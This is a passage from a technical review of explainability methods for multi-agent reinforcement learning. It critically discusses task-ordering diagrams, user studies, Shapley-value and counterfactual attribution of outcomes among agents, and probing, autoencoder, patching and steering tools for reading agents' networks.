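Both methods need a record of joint states in which all the agents' actions line up step by step. Decentralised agents may have no common clock, and each records only its own observations, actions and rewards. If robot I finishes one task and robot IV finishes another, their records don't show which task was finished first, so the records can't be combined into a single sequence of joint steps.

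Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a partial order instead, which states that some tasks came before others and leaves the rest open. They draw it as a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones. For one run of the team, the algorithm works like this:

1. Extract from each agent's record the sequence of tasks it completed.
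2. Create one node for each task and label it with every agent that took part.
3. For each agent, draw an arrow from each of its tasks to its next one.
4. Remove every arrow that a longer route makes redundant.

For the three robots in the previous example, robot II's record gives an arrow from fire to obstacle, robot I's gives one from obstacle to victim, and robot III's gives one from fire to victim. The last arrow is redundant, so the shared tasks are enough to form a single chain from fire to obstacle to victim. If a fourth robot checks the stairs alone, no arrow connects the stairs to the chain, and that robot may have checked them at any of four points in the order.

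The algorithm never reverses the order of any agent's own tasks, and every agent's full sequence appears along some path. These guarantees cover a single run and assume that agents finish a shared task at the same moment.

To answer questions, the program combines diagrams from many runs. For a "when" question, it finds the task's node and marks as uncertain every task that is neither before nor after it. The answer uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. For example, task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can complete task C, and task B may also need to be complete. The word "may" covers both real preconditions and tasks that merely happened elsewhere at an unknown time. In a warehouse test with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the "when" answer contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

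Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four domains with up to 9 agents or 19 tasks. In most of these, an agent could see only one cell in each direction. They used one set of policies from centralised training and another from agents that trained separately. Processing 100 runs took less than a second. For nine search-and-rescue robots, the diagram of a single run had 8 nodes on average. The 100 runs gave 100 different diagrams, with about 800 nodes in total, while a baseline that draws a separate graph for each agent described all 100 runs with 534 nodes.

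### What the user studies tested

In each study, the same participants used both the new explanations and a baseline, and answered questions for bonus payments. The participants came from university mailing lists.

| Paper | New explanation | Baseline | Participants | Mean correct answers, new and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Summary chart | Animation of the same path | 116 | 1.8 and 0.9 of 2 |
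| 2022 | Filtered answers | Unfiltered answers | 116 | 5.2 and 2.3 of 6 |
| 2023 | Reasons for every failure in a plan | Reason for the first failure only | 88 | 3.1 and 0.6 of 4 |
| 2026 | Task assignments and ordering rules | A separate graph for each agent | 20 | 4.25 and 3.1 of 6 |
| 2026 | Answers with "must" and "may" | Merged answers for single agents | 21 | Higher for all three question types |

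The differences are large and statistically significant. The degrees of freedom in the 2022 significance tests (462 and 1,390) match the number of answers rather than the number of people (116), so the tests seem to treat every answer as independent. This overstates the certainty, although differences this large would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

The baseline explanations often lacked information needed to answer the questions. Participants in the 2023 study read why a second plan failed, then judged whether a third would work. In the paper's sample question, the third plan deals with the fire first, which addresses the first reason for the failure, but sends robot I alone to rescue the victim. Someone who had seen only the first reason would naturally expect the plan to work. The baseline score of 0.6 was below the 1.3 expected from random choice among "yes", "no"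 and "not sure", so the incomplete explanations probably misled people.

The questions are also closely tied to the explanations. Several sample questions begin "Based on the explanation" and ask participants to apply a sentence to another map or plan. Correct answers show that people can understand the sentences and reason from them. However, the explanations cover tasks and their preconditions, and none of the sample questions concerns a collision or another dangerous interaction. Better scores therefore don't indicate that a person would foresee an unsafe interaction that the explanation leaves out.

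Participants' ratings don't reliably show whether an explanation has such gaps. In the 2023 study, participants rated the full explanations significantly higher than the baseline for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering questions, but not for completeness, even though the baseline omitted some failures. Boggess and colleagues suggest that this was because participants didn't know how many failures there were.

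Evidence from single-agent settings supports this. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify which of the four goals an agent had from an explanation. With the best method, a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, people answered correctly 53.0% of the time. With a description of the agent's next action, they did so only 28.7% of the time, little better than chance, yet they rated their understanding of the two almost equally (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5). When the agent was trying to lose a life, people who saw the video recognised this in 45 of 100 cases and chose "survive" in another 21.

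*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses similar prediction tests for interacting vehicles. It scores explanations of driving partly by whether a reader can use them to predict a vehicle's final goal and next manoeuvre. This comes closer to predicting an interaction, since a driver who wrongly predicts another car's next manoeuvre may hit it.

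Explanations may also work differently when the person is part of the team. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a trained partner. At every step, the partner's upper network picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a lower network carries it out. A program announced the current subtask as text or speech, for instance when the human was in the way, while a control group got no announcements.

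People with explanations scored 114 points on average and those without scored 125, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but large effects. Spoken explanations lowered people's sense of partnership with the agent to 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 without explanations. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to the way the agent chooses its subtasks. An announcement accurately reports the agent's current subtask, but the agent chooses again at the next step and may switch to another. One participant noticed that the agent would announce one action and then do another, and began to watch its movements instead. At a crossing, a person who relied on such an announcement could step in front of the robot.

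Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, ran a small expert study with MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player controls many units. One policy commands all of a player's units, so the units form a team but do not have separate policies. The program reduces the game to counts of each type of unit and draws an arrow from one count to another when the estimated effect is reliably above or below zero. The experts found the graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategy, but the study relied on their own ratings. The estimates also assume that the counts include every relevant variable, but the counts leave out the units' positions, which can plausibly affect which units survive and which the player builds next.

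### Rare joint states

An explanation based on recorded encounters can leave out a rare interaction. If the two robots at the crossing collide in 5.3% of encounters, a record of 100 encounters will almost certainly include a collision. If they collide in 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that the record will contain none. The extra runs in the 2023 method don't solve this problem, because the method uses them to search for behaviour that fits the user's plan. It would search for a collision only if the user had asked about one.

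Merging states can also remove a recorded collision from the graph. The search-and-rescue features describe the tasks each robot has detected and completed, but not the distance between robots. Two robots that have just collided may therefore have the same features as two robots on opposite sides of the victim. A user can add a feature for "another robot is in my cell" and ask when it becomes true. This would make the graph useful for diagnosing collisions in the runs, but the user has to think of the danger first.

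Even an event that is kept in the graph may not be shown to the reader. The 2022 chart shows only the most probable path, and the 2026 summary study displayed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. With nine search-and-rescue robots, all 100 diagrams were different, so three plans would cover 3% of the runs.

Filtered answers to "what" questions have the same effect. The unfiltered answer about the drone was that, when it detects the victim, it can rescue the victim, move or wait. The filtered answer was that it is most likely to rescue the victim. The crossing robots each Go with probability 0.1 while both are waiting, so a filtered answer would be that each robot is most likely to Wait. That answer is accurate, but it omits Go, the only action that can cause a collision.

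## How can an outcome be divided among the agents that caused it?

To divide an outcome among agents, researchers mostly use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to split a joint payout. A team's shared reward doesn't show how much each robot mattered. Neither does a summary of the team's plan, which can name the robots that rescued a victim, or a recording, which can show which robots collided.

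### Three agents and a door

Suppose a door opens if agent A acts together with B or C. Let v(S) be the result that a group S achieves on its own. Here v(S) is 1 if S contains A and at least one of the other two, and 0 otherwise. An agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

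N is the full team of n agents, and S runs over every group that leaves out agent i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins them.

Three agents can join in six orders. In the order A, B, C, the door opens when B joins, and in A, C, B it opens when C joins. In the other four orders, B or C joins before A, so the door opens when A joins. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 = 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

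A simpler method removes one agent at a time from the full team. Without A the door stays shut, so A scores 1. If only B or only C is removed, the door still opens because the other is there, so B and C each score 0.

Now suppose that opening the door caused an accident. The scores 1, 0 and 0 show that A is the only agent whose removal alone would have prevented it. But the zeros don't rule out B and C as causes, because removing both would also have prevented it. With more redundancy, every agent can score 0, as would happen if B and C could each open the door alone. Shapley values do give credit to redundant agents, but they don't predict the effect of replacing one. B's value is 1/6, although replacing B alone would have changed nothing.

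At the crossing, removing one robot at a time has the opposite fault. A collision requires both robots, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 for a single collision. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. They always add up to the full team's result minus the result with no agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a theorem that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: agents that contribute equally get equal scores, and an agent's score depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise.

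A method called "Shapley" may not average over groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, starts from the formula above but gives each agent the reward lost when that agent alone is masked. For the door, this would again be 1, 0 and 0. Even a true Shapley value discards information. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) shows that one fixed number per agent can't account for interaction. For example, A's value of 2/3 doesn't show that A adds 0 to an empty room and 1 to a room that contains B.

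### What an absent agent does

The formula needs the result of every group, but most simulators can't run a trained team with an agent missing, so the missing agent's actions have to be replaced. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) tried three replacements: no action, random actions, and the actions of another trained agent from the group.

The substitute can change the score completely. Take a collision in which both crossing robots chose Go:

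| Substitute for an absent robot | Collision probability with 0, 1 and 2 of the real robots | Shapley value of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always Waits | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes half the time | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.375 |
| Always Goes | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Each row compares the robots with a different baseline. The first uses stationary robots, and the last uses equally reckless ones, so neither robot made anything worse relative to that last baseline.

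Heuillet and colleagues found large differences of this kind in Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from trees that stop producing if stripped bare. Scores with idle substitutes differed from scores with borrowed actions by an average of 73.1 reward units, compared with a whole-team reward of about 450. Scores with random and borrowed actions differed by only 20.5. The idle substitutes gave higher scores, and Heuillet and colleagues recommend them as the most faithful, arguing that randomly moving agents do damage that lowers the scores.

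That explanation doesn't fit the formula. Exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team of only substitutes. The full team's reward is the same in both cases, so lower scores overall mean the random substitutes earned more than the idle ones, presumably by picking some apples by chance.

An agent that does nothing can still affect the outcome by blocking the others' way and appearing in their observations, as *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) points out. When an agent is idle or removed, the others may also not have learned to handle the change. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several language-model agents each describe one region of an image and another combines their descriptions. Removing one description tests both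 how much it contributed and how well the combining agent handles an input unlike those it trained on. Similarly, a robot team might fail without robot B because B did essential work, or only because its partners never trained without it.

### The number of groups

An exact calculation for n agents needs the results of all 2<sup>n</sup> possible groups, which is 8 for three agents and over a million for twenty. In a random environment, each result is an average over many episodes. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sample the groups. For each agent, they repeatedly draw a random group, run one episode with the agent and one without it, and average the differences. For a team of twenty, a thousand samples per agent take 40,000 episodes, whereas a thousand episodes for every possible group would take about a billion. Sampling is still slow, and a thousand samples with five agents in Harvest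 took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

The groups also have to be sampled with probabilities given by the weights in the formula. If every group is equally likely, the average converges to a different measure, the Banzhaf index. In the door example, the Banzhaf index gives the agents 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4 instead of 1.

Mahjoub and colleagues avoid groups altogether. At each time step, their program copies the environment once per agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing for that step while the others act normally. An agent's importance is the average loss of reward:

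I<sub>i</sub> = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> (r<sup>t</sup> − r<sup>t</sup><sub>−i</sub>)

T is the number of steps, r<sup>t</sup> is the team's reward at step t, and r<sup>t</sup><sub>−i</sub> is the reward when agent i does nothing. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, whereas computing exact Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents took about two hours.

Mahjoub and colleagues say their measure isn't mathematically equivalent to the Shapley value. It fails to account for redundancy, as in the door example. It also compares rewards within a single step, so it gives no credit for an action whose reward comes later. A warehouse robot that moves aside to let another through gets no credit for that step if the delivery comes ten steps later.

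*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) suggests tracing relevance backwards through the networks as another way to avoid the computation. The paper offers this as a direction for research and reports no experiment.

### Tests against known contributions

Attribution methods are hard to test because the correct attribution is usually unknown. Heuillet and colleagues first tested Shapley values in a game in which three predators chase a prey. They trained five teams and compared each predator's Shapley value with the number of times it caught the prey. Both measures ranked the predators in the same order, whether the predators were equally fast or had speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. With equal speeds, the Shapley values estimated by sampling were within about 5% of the exact ones on average. However, catches are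 an imperfect standard because a predator can also contribute by driving the prey towards a teammate.

Heuillet and colleagues' Harvest experiment is more convincing because they acted on the result. One of six agents had a Shapley value near zero, and recordings showed it wandering without picking apples. They removed it from the map, and the team's reward stayed at about 450.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested their measure on games that record individual rewards but hide them from the agents. In a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, with four agents each, the measure correlated strongly with these rewards and with exact Shapley values, although the Shapley values ranked the agents slightly more consistently. In another foraging test, three agents had fixed strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and the measure ranked them correctly. These games suit the measure well because the reward arrives as soon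 as an agent collects food or delivers a shelf.

Mahjoub and colleagues also used importance scores for diagnosis. On one foraging task, agents trained with the MAA2C algorithm did better than those trained with MAPPO and had more equal scores. They take this as a sign of better cooperation, but the comparison uses only one training run per algorithm and doesn't show that equal scores caused the better result.

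*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores every agent at every step, which an average over episodes can't do. The method trains a second policy for each agent to choose when to replace that agent's action with a random one. These policies are trained to randomise as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward close to its original level. An agent counts as important if its actions are rarely randomised.

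Chen and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks in StarCraft battles, simulated football and particle navigation. The agents' true contributions were not known in any of these tasks, so they randomised the top-ranked agent's action at every step and measured how much the reward changed. The change was 11% to 118% larger when their method ranked the agents than when three other methods did. This test favours their method, which trains on the same kind of randomisation. In a separate test, they added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. In a battle with 27 units on the team, this lowered the reward by 1.41 with their method's ranking, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 with the others. In a survey of 36 people, 75% found the method's choices closer to their intuition.

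Doing well on these tests doesn't solve the redundancy problem. At the door, the masking policies could randomise the actions of B or C without changing the outcome, but not both. They would learn to leave A's actions and those of one other agent unchanged, and the choice between B and C would be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues' scores are therefore better for finding a small set of agents whose actions matter than for dividing responsibility for an accident among everyone involved.

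### Effects that pass through other agents

If the east robot had braked, the north robot might have acted differently too. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduced a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through the later actions of chosen agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a full breakdown of a single action's effect in a recorded run.

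One method uses a structural causal model, which treats each action and each new state as a fixed function of what came before and a random term that represents luck. The method infers which values of the random terms fit the recorded run, changes one action, and replays the rest of the run with those same values. The average change in the outcome is the action's total counterfactual effect. The method then splits this effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment.

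Suppose that the robots collide only if the east robot drives on at one tick and the north robot enters at the next. In the recorded run, both happened. The north robot would have waited if it had seen the east robot brake:

| | North robot enters, as recorded | North robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **East robot drives on, as recorded** | Collision | No collision |
| **East robot brakes** | No collision | No collision |

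Braking would have prevented one collision. Either the north robot's response (top right) or the east robot's braking (bottom left) would have been enough by itself, so adding the two effects would count two prevented collisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the environment's part after the agents have responded, as the difference between the top right and bottom right cells. Here that difference is zero, so the whole effect is assigned to the response. Measuring the two parts in the opposite order would assign it all to the braking. Both orders always give the correct total, but when causes are redundant, the split depends on the order.

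The part of the effect that passes through agents is then divided among them using Shapley values. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6% passed through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the separate effects of the two decision-makers differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values add up to the joint effect by construction.

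In this breakdown, an agent that influences the outcome only through other agents can receive a score of zero. In a delivery game, a language model planner gave instructions to two trained agents. When the experimenters made one agent pick up a different object, the planner changed its instruction. The planner still scored zero because it can't affect the environment directly, and the agent that followed the new instruction received the full score.

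The counterfactuals depend on assumptions, because different causal models can match the same recorded data and disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the random terms are independent and satisfy a monotonicity condition, and acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. *MACIE* (2025) replaces one agent's actions throughout an episode with those of a baseline policy and predicts the others' responses with a learned causal model, so errors in that model affect the scores.

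*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) studies language-model agents. It redraws one decision from the unchanged policy and runs the agent forward many times to get a distribution of outcomes. It tests the method on synthetic models with known causal effects. Redrawing measures how much the outcome depends on chance at that step, so a robot that always chooses Go would score zero because every redraw would also be Go.

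### Contribution, causation and blame

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two vehicles that approach a snowy junction and don't brake. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib replace absent vehicles with ones that do their best to avoid a crash. The crash probability is then 1 with both real vehicles, 0.6 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second, and 0.12 with neither. The Shapley values are

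first vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle scores higher because it had the better chance of stopping. The scores add up to 0.88, since a crash probability of 0.12 was unavoidable. The model starts at the junction, so the second vehicle's score doesn't account for its setting out in snow with poor grip. Mu and Najib don't claim to formalise moral responsibility.

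A contribution score divides an outcome among agents relative to a chosen substitute for each agent's behavior. A causal claim is about whether the outcome of a particular run would have been different if an agent had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility under which each supporter of a candidate who wins 11–0 is less responsible for the win than if the vote had been 6–5. Blame also depends on what the agent knew, and they define its degree as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that also accounts for what is normal or typical.

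Formal blame scores also have problems. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) divide the gap between the reward a team earned and the best it could have earned. In the earlier game where two agents settle for 4 points instead of 10, neither can improve the result alone, so removing one agent's error at a time assigns no blame for the missing 6 points. The Shapley value assigns 3 to each agent, but it can also increase an agent's blame after that agent switches to a policy that earns the team more, which could discourage improvement.

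Suppose fog blinds both cameras at the crossing, both robots choose Go, and they collide. If Wait is the substitute action, each robot contributed half of the collision. Each robot's Go was also a cause, because the collision wouldn't have happened if that robot had waited. Blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, depends on how likely each robot thought it was that another robot was hidden in the fog, and a trained network may hold no such estimate. An investigator might instead blame the engineers who deployed the robots without testing them in fog, but a score that divides the collision between the two robots leaves out the engineers.

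## Which tools for looking inside one network transfer to several?

Assigning each robot half the responsibility for a collision doesn't explain why either network output the action Go. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to turn an observation into an action. Most of the tools for examining activations come from work on image classifiers and language models.

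Poupart and colleagues argue that these tools suit teams of agents because they are post hoc, so engineers can use them on existing policies and even during training. Designing every agent to be readable may become harder as the number of agents grows. This is a reasonable argument for trying the tools, but Poupart and colleagues call their research directions "speculative", and most of the multi-agent applications they list are proposals.

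Each team member's policy is an ordinary network, so every tool described below runs on it unchanged and reveals something about that network. But a claim about interaction, such as "the north robot waits because it expects the east robot to go", needs more evidence.

### Which inputs drive an action

Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the output. SHAP, a widely used method, applies Shapley values to input features instead of agents. For single agents, researchers also draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a policy.

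*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to simulated prey that had learned to evade predators. The prey lost a point when a predator touched them and a small amount for moving. They formed herds even though they got no reward for staying together. SHAP ranked the position of the nearest predator as the strongest influence on how a prey turned.

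Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey without certain inputs. Herds still formed when the prey couldn't observe their neighbours' orientations, but not when they couldn't observe relative positions. This shows which inputs prey need to learn herding, but not which inputs the original policy uses, because a retrained policy may learn to herd in another way.

The same study introduces the Agent Response Map. At one moment in a run, a program places a virtual prey at each point in the environment, feeds what that prey would observe into the policy network, and colours the point according to the output. The map has a sharp edge along the boundary where the nearest predator changes from one to another. Real prey gathered near this boundary, at an average distance of about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for prey in three hand-written flocking models.

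The real agents can't see the virtual one, so they don't react to it. The map therefore shows how one policy responds to a frozen scene. The evidence about the group comes from the real prey, which returned to the boundary within 30 seconds after the predators stopped moving.

### Reading a partner from a network's activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe has the form

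ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations. The experimenter fits w and b to recorded situations in which the true value is known. If the probe also works on new runs, the activations contain information about that quantity in a form that a simple formula can read. Probes have found familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Related work on single agents has isolated goal representations in maze-solving networks and signs of planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

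With several agents, the quantity can be a fact about another agent. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) studies Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down and the lowest total wins. The paper extends MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of a game and plans with it. The extended network also predicts the winner and each player's rank, and it adds labels to its activations to mark whose perspective it is evaluating.

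Haile fitted probes to 44,179 decisions from 150 games and scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the extended network's activations after the labels were added scored 0.168 for the total of the opponent's face-down cards and 0.076 for the player's own. Probes on the unmodified network and on the extended network before labelling scored below zero for both.

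Even 0.168 is weak evidence that the network has a belief about the opponent's cards. The total depends partly on the number of face-down cards, which everyone can see. Because the average card is worth about 5 points, a probe could score above zero from that number alone. Decisions from the same game also resemble one another, so if the training and test sets share games, a probe can score well by identifying the game. Haile reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention splitting the data by game.

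*IRumAI* (2026), a study of Indian rummy, handles both problems better. It splits the data by game and compares the probe with card counting, which gives equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere. The 13 cards that the probe ranked highest included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, 9.9 percentage points more than card counting achieved. The network had therefore retained more information than elimination alone provides, probably from the cards the opponent had picked up and discarded.

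Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for models of partners in a cooperative task. They trained a recurrent agent to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do, and its only reward came from cooking and serving soup. At the start of an episode, probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than chance, but their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of the partner.

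Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign jobs. It was lowest for agents that had trained with equally varied partners but couldn't assign jobs, even lower than for agents trained with a single partner. This suggests that agents learn to store information about a partner when they can act on it. But an agent that assigns jobs may also see its partner do more kinds of work, which would give it more information to store.

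When the experimenters replaced the partner with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and its hidden states moved towards those typical of the new partner. This shows that the agent adapted to its partner, but not that it used the information the probes had read, because Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't change that information and observe the effect.

### Information that the policy doesn't use

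Suppose the two robots at the crossing obey a traffic light. The north robot's network records only whether its own light is green. Whenever that light is green, the east robot waits. A probe trained on the north robot's activations can therefore predict the east robot's action perfectly, although the north network contains nothing about the east robot. If the east robot starts to ignore its light, the probe will fail and the north robot will still Go on green.

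Agents in a team share surroundings, react to one another and often train together, so their states are correlated. The main risk in probing them is that a probe can decode a partner's plan from a signal that merely accompanies the plan, or from information that the policy stores but never uses. Probes for collusion have the same problem.

In practice, linear probes can read information from a network without showing that the network uses it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a single network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Probes could read many facts about the puzzles from it, but removing the directions they used changed its behaviour about as little as removing random directions.

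*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a language model that moved through a grid to collect a key and unlock a door. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key. But editing the activations gave only limited control over its actions. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway.

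Sometimes a network does use the information that a probe finds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes experiments on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the position of the pieces, and editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its predicted moves to fit the new position.

Better data can remove some misleading correlations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) probed single agents whose tasks depended on a hidden state, using data from the agents' own play and then from random play. In ten tasks, the probes looked better than they should have on data from the agents' own play, because the agents visited some states much more often than others. A team experiment could randomise the partners' actions while recording data. That would expose the misleading correlation behind the traffic-light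 probe, but a probe that passed this test could still be decoding information that the agent does not use.

### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches for candidate features without labels. This helps because networks often store many features in overlapping patterns, so a single activation rarely has a meaning anyone can name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains this problem for a robot policy.

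The autoencoder's first part converts the activations x into a usually longer list of numbers f, and its second part reconstructs the activations from that list as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features, so most entries in f are zero for any given input. Researchers then try to name each feature by examining the situations in which it is most active.

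*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero. Some features seemed to represent the safety of pieces or a threat from a rook, but these were hand-picked examples. A probe that used the features to distinguish good continuations from poor ones had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.54 to 0.58.

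*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that makes features easier to check. An agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and learns which rule applies from whether the game accepts its moves. One feature was active when the agent opened by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that worked about half the time because it was correct under only one rule. Features that were at least 80% precise covered 78.5% of decisions about shapes and all decisions about buckets. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's choices, so it is less surprising that some features matched the chosen bucket. They didn't test whether altering features changed the agent's behaviour.

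Sparse autoencoders are not always better than probes at finding a known quantity. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which autoencoder features didn't consistently beat simple linear methods. For language-model agents, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses features from a separate model to tag the text that agents write and track how that text changes during training. The tags describe the agents' behaviour but don't come from the agents' own networks.

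### Copying and pushing activations

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. For the north robot, the experimenter could proceed like this:

1. Record the activations when the camera shows the east robot and the policy chooses Wait.
2. Run the network on an empty image, for which it chooses Go.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations of one component with those from the first.

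If the robot now chooses Wait, the copied activations were enough to change the decision. A full search repeats this test for every component, so it is slow for large networks. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the result depends on which runs the experimenter compares and how they measure the change.

Circuit analysis uses such interventions to find which components together perform a particular computation. Path patching, for example, changes only the signal that passes from one component to another. One well-known circuit, in the language model GPT-2 Small, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that circuit analysis often takes considerable manual effort.

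In a team without direct messages, two networks affect each other through the environment. The east robot's network chooses an action, the action changes what the north camera shows, and the north network responds. A circuit found inside one network covers only part of this loop. Poupart and colleagues suggest using causal interventions to decode learned messages and circuit discovery to isolate the part of a shared network that chooses actions, but they test neither.

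Steering changes activations to produce a desired behaviour. The simplest version adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

One way to obtain v is to subtract the average activations in runs without the behaviour from the average in runs with it. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tests such methods against a baseline of random activation changes, using a single agent that can reach its goal by two routes.

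*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test on a team. Eight simulated drones flew to their goals using copies of one policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers edited the policy's activations to try to change the drones' speeds and, in a separate task, to keep two groups of four in square formations. In every test, all the drones kept flying and reacting to one another after the edits.

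A fixed edit along one autoencoder feature, adapted from work on single robots, slightly reduced the error in individual drones' speeds and left 99.0% of runs free of collisions. In the formation task, where the goal depends on several drones at once, the same kind of edit increased the error in the distances between drones from 28.0% to 46.6%. Only 22.3% of runs were free of collisions, compared with 99.5% for the original policy.

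Das and colleagues got much better results with a second network that chose new edits at every step. The formation error fell to 8.6%, and 98.5% of runs were free of collisions. As a control, they inserted the autoencoder without editing any features, and the drones flew almost as before, so the improvement came from the edits.

However, the second network received information about the teammates' positions and trained on a reward for keeping formation. Its success shows that changing the drones' activations can coordinate them, but not that the original policy already represented formations or used those representations to fly. Das and colleagues also give no formal safety guarantee for the edited team.

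### Rerunning the encounter

A test of whether a policy uses a belief about its partner has to combine several of these tools. Suppose a probe reads "the east robot is about to Go" from the north robot's memory. The test could run as follows:

1. Fit the probe on some encounters and check it on others, against a baseline that uses only public information.
2. Save the full state of a new encounter, including both robots' memories and the random seed.
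3. Change the north robot's memory so that the probe reads Go instead of Wait.
4. Continue the encounter and let both robots react normally.
5. Return to the saved state and repeat with control edits, such as a change of the same size in a random direction.
6. Compare the outcomes over many encounters.

The control matters because any large enough edit can disrupt a network. If the north robot waits more often after both edits, the experiment shows only that the robot is sensitive to disturbance. It is safer to take the new memory from a real encounter in which the east robot was moving quickly, since arbitrary edits can create memories that no run would produce. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which an agent starts with a memory transplanted from an earlier episode with the same partner.

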